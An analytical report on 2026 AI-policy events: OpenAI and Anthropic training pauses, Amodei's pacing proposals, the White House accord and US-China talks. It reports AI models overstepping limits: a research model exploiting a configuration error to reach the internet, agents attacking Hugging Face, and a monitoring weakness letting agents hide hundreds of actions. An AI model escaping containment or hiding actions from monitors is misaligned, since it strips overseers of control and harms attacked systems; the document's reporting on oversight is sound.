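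OpenAI paused the training of powerful models for two weeks in August, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause. The company also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Permanently using that much computing power for monitoring may restrain a company more than a short pause does.

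In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that the pause lasted 11 days. Three weeks later, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, said they had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

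Anthropic's delay was longer. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

| Company | What it interrupted | For how long | What else it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of powerful models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Continued smaller training runs, and released Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed before outside reviewers had verified its fixes |
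| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Released two new frontier models that month |

Both companies kept competing during these months. Google announced no comparable delay and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Anthropic's proposals.

The same page quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, Anthropic gave up between 12 and 23 percent of the American lead over China, if its next model would have set that lead. Aschenbrenner had recommended something similar in 2024, when he wanted the leader to use part of its lead to work on safety, but MIRI wants a halt, which would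 go much further.

### What Amodei said had changed his mind

Anthropic had started talking about a slowdown before the July incidents. In a 4 June report on AI systems that help to build their successors, it supported a pause provided that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. The company suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model.

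This offer committed Anthropic to very little, since no company or country had agreed to stop. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

Three months later, Amodei was more definite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He said two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause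 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This is the most direct account any executive has given of what moved him, and neither of the two reasons he named was a campaign. He mentioned FLI's 2023 proposal for a pause only to say that it had "made little sense" at the time. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models show in detail what can go wrong.

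In his essay, he also links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the site of the employees' July letter of that name. He may have adopted the phrase because his own staff were using it, but he doesn't say the letter changed his mind.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step. Musk agreed with Amodei in general, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold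 new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about systems that escape or improve themselves inside a laboratory.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. The speed limit is a waiting period between training a model and using it to develop the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

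Six METR researchers had already gained employee-like access to new Claude models in mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic had also paused public releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, though it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

Critics looked at who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race, was preparing to go public, and had boasted about a potential $30 trillion market. He granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but did not want the industry to police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worried instead that the large laboratories would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

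A company in the lead has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down together, but much less reason to slow down alone, so the six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than the essays. But investors don't seem to have thought the delay would cost much. Anthropic's shares, listed earlier that month, rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

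### The White House accord

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is the strategic-advantage message, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the winner loses control of the AI it built.

His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. No law stops a company from slowing down. But Amodei was asking for government help because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, and companies that agree on a common pace may break competition law.

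On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted that the accord also asks companies to prevent models from hacking other systems in unintended ways, after disclosures by three of the signatories. The incidents had therefore influenced the administration's policy too.

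The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. It names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

On 3 December the White House met the companies again, and they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors' findings, and what the companies do about them, will matter much more than whether the auditors are hired on time. None of the deadlines limits how fast a company may improve its models.

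Trump also made the campaigners' vocabulary harder to use. On the day he signed the accord, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the new term captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". ControlAI has always insisted that it wants to ban only superintelligence. If the government calls an ordinary chatbot superintelligent, a ban on superintelligence will sound like a ban on chatbots. The order required agencies to propose a federal definition by late November, but a definition broad enough to fit the president's usage would be useless in a bill like Sanders and Casar's.

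### China's objections and the dialogue with Washington

According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, said the proposal aimed to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

China had some grounds for this complaint. Amodei's plan would coordinate democracies first, keep the controls on chip exports and protect the American lead. China would have to accept a slower race in which it stayed behind. MIRI's draft agreement would bind both countries equally and give each a veto over inspections, so China's reaction to Amodei's plan is weak evidence of how it would respond to MIRI's. The American government would find MIRI's agreement harder to accept than Amodei's plan.

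After Xi's visit in late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted the two governments to agree first on the main dangers. His examples included criminals or other groups outside government, and also "uncontrollable agents," which made loss of control a proposed topic for the talks.

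The next meeting was due in Shenzhen in November but had not taken place by the 17th. That day, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China was close enough to the lead to believe it could catch up.

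If a warning channel let each country learn about the other's accidents, their estimates of the danger might come closer together, though possibly by moving toward the lower one. Closer estimates could help, because in the two-country game a halt failed when one government thought the danger was small and the other thought it was large. The channel would still not tell either country whether the other had stopped, which each would need to know before stopping itself.

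### Pacing against prohibition

After Amodei's September essay, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, attacked the idea of pacing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". If nobody can control superintelligence, reaching it in 2030 instead of 2028 only delays the catastrophe by two years.

In his second essay, Amodei argues that careful training, testing and inspection can make the risks of AI very small, and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice". He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

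Amodei and Miotti disagree mostly about how much an extra year would reduce the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of losing control is 40% today. If each year of delay cuts it by a quarter, two years bring it down to 22.5%, and pacing saves a great many lives on average. If delay has no effect, the risk stays at 40%. Amodei is betting on something like the first case, while Miotti describes the second. Someone who accepts the first could still want a ban, because 22.5% is far more risk than most people would accept when boarding a plane.

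Miotti's "nothing" is too strong even on his own view, because an extra two years would give governments more time to negotiate the ban he wants. His better argument is that a slower race with evaluators and waiting periods could look like a solution, and legislators might then stop looking for another. Duleba had feared that compromise in general could have this effect. Representative Casar answered Amodei's second essay by saying that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that Congress had to ban AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

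On paper, the two positions are closer than this exchange suggests. If Amodei's fifth principle became law with strict thresholds, no company could develop superintelligence until it had shown that it could do so safely, which is close to the first condition in FLI's Statement. The outcome would then depend mostly on who sets the thresholds. FLI would require a broad scientific consensus and the public's consent, while Amodei would have a regulator apply standards that are not yet written.

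Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and in February it had withdrawn a more specific promise to pause. In the condition it set in June, Anthropic also acknowledged that stopping alone would not end the danger.

A ban also faces the problem of making China comply. Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and seek bilateral agreements, backed by "credible deterrence" and the West's control over advanced chips. He says this does not require a global regulator. The United States would still have to join and accept the same limits, but its president has said that whoever wins AI wins.

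### Whether the campaigns slowed the race

If the campaigns had slowed the companies, some restraint would probably have followed the book and the Statement in the autumn of 2025, before anything else happened that could explain it. Executives would probably also have mentioned the campaigners' arguments and moved toward their demands.

In the first nine months after the Statement, Anthropic dropped its pledge and the largest companies raised their spending. Anthropic's conditional offer in June and Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which described political institutions as very slow, did come before the attack on Hugging Face. But the company said it made the offer because of how quickly AI was taking over AI research, and it didn't interrupt any training at that point. OpenAI's pauses began only after the incidents.

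Campaigners may have had more influence on the people who work for these companies. The employees' letter asked for a slowdown. According to Miotti, Jacob Coxon said when he left Anthropic that the people building superintelligence fear it might soon kill everyone. MIRI has argued much the same for years. It is unclear from his resignation alone whether Coxon and his colleagues reached that belief through MIRI's writing, their own work or both.

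Miotti comes closest to arguing that the campaigns are succeeding. He points to growing political momentum, the bills in Britain and America, and Vice President J.D. Vance's remark to AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But the administration did not order a halt after Vance's remark, and even Miotti credits Coxon more than his own campaign with getting lawmakers to pay attention.

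### Whether the warnings fed the race

Warnings about AI could also have made things worse, as critics said of MIRI's early influence on the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. If the newer campaigns had this effect, builders or investors would be citing the campaigns' warnings as a reason to hurry, or governments would be treating claims that superintelligence is dangerous as claims that it is powerful.

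Companies expected to make money from AI, which explains the sharp rise in their spending after the campaigns began more simply than the campaigns do. Karpf thinks any new technology develops in whatever direction makes money unless regulation changes the incentives. None of the companies cited MIRI or ControlAI when explaining its plans. Trump borrowed the word "superintelligence", but companies had been using it too, and he would have wanted America to win even if no one had campaigned against AI.

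In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argued that "doomerism" can backfire in a different way. He used the term for treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way and calling for extreme action without enough evidence. He wanted people to discuss risks in a "sober, fact-based" way that could survive political change. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read this as blaming people worried about AI risk for the backlash against safety efforts, and called that story false and unhelpful.

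Amodei's theory predicts that opponents of regulation would cite the alarmists to justify their position. Trump cited winning as his reason for opposing a slowdown, and China cited American dominance. The theory may hold for some of the public or some investors, since people do mock the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't explain the two governments' positions in 2026. It also predicts that blunt campaigns would lose support as they grew, but the number of British politicians willing to ask for a ban rose.

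This charge is more convincing when applied to Anthropic, because a company that warns about AI while building it can intensify the race in a way that campaigners calling for a ban do not. Amodei says that a careful company in the lead can pull its competitors toward better safety practices, a process he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that to do this Anthropic must also race to superintelligence, which induces others to do the same. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

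### Whether the incidents explain the change

If the campaigns had little effect on the companies, the companies should show restraint after accidents and stop once they believe they have fixed the problem. OpenAI's conduct fits this very well. It paused after the July attack and again after the September escape, and resumed within weeks each time. The accord's clause about hacking and Bessent's list of dangers also fit, as does Wiblin's view that the attack and Coxon's resignation influenced Congress most.

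Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered Anthropic's delay, according to the Freedom Bunker page, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. But he had already given the Hugging Face attack and the rate at which AI was speeding up its own development as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He could have observed both without the public campaigns.

Skeptics of the industry would add that even this restraint, a few weeks of lost training at two of several leading companies, was slight. Alberto expected governments to block a slowdown because technology gives them power, and this restraint would not prove him wrong.

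Bessent treated the attack on Hugging Face as a management failure, which calls for liability and better security, while Amodei treated it as an early case of misaligned AI, which calls for slower AI development. Campaigners had spent two years teaching politicians a third interpretation, that such incidents were small examples of something nobody would be able to stop later.

The two causes worked together most clearly in Britain. ControlAI had written a version of its bill by May, two months before the attack. Miotti presents the parliamentarians' September letter to the Prime Minister as a response to Coxon's warning three days earlier. The warning may well have helped, but more than 70 politicians could hardly have agreed on a ban in three days unless ControlAI had already briefed many of them and given them a text.

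Wiblin expects this pattern to recur on a larger scale. He guesses that only another event at least as shocking will change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override his veto, and that "ban superintelligence" will then become the slogan because it is simple enough for the public to understand. He therefore wants people to draft good laws beforehand. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) says governments should act without waiting for another warning. His organization's draft laws would be ready whether or not one comes. Bourgon had hoped the same of MIRI's drafts in 2024, when he was planning for a disaster short of extinction.
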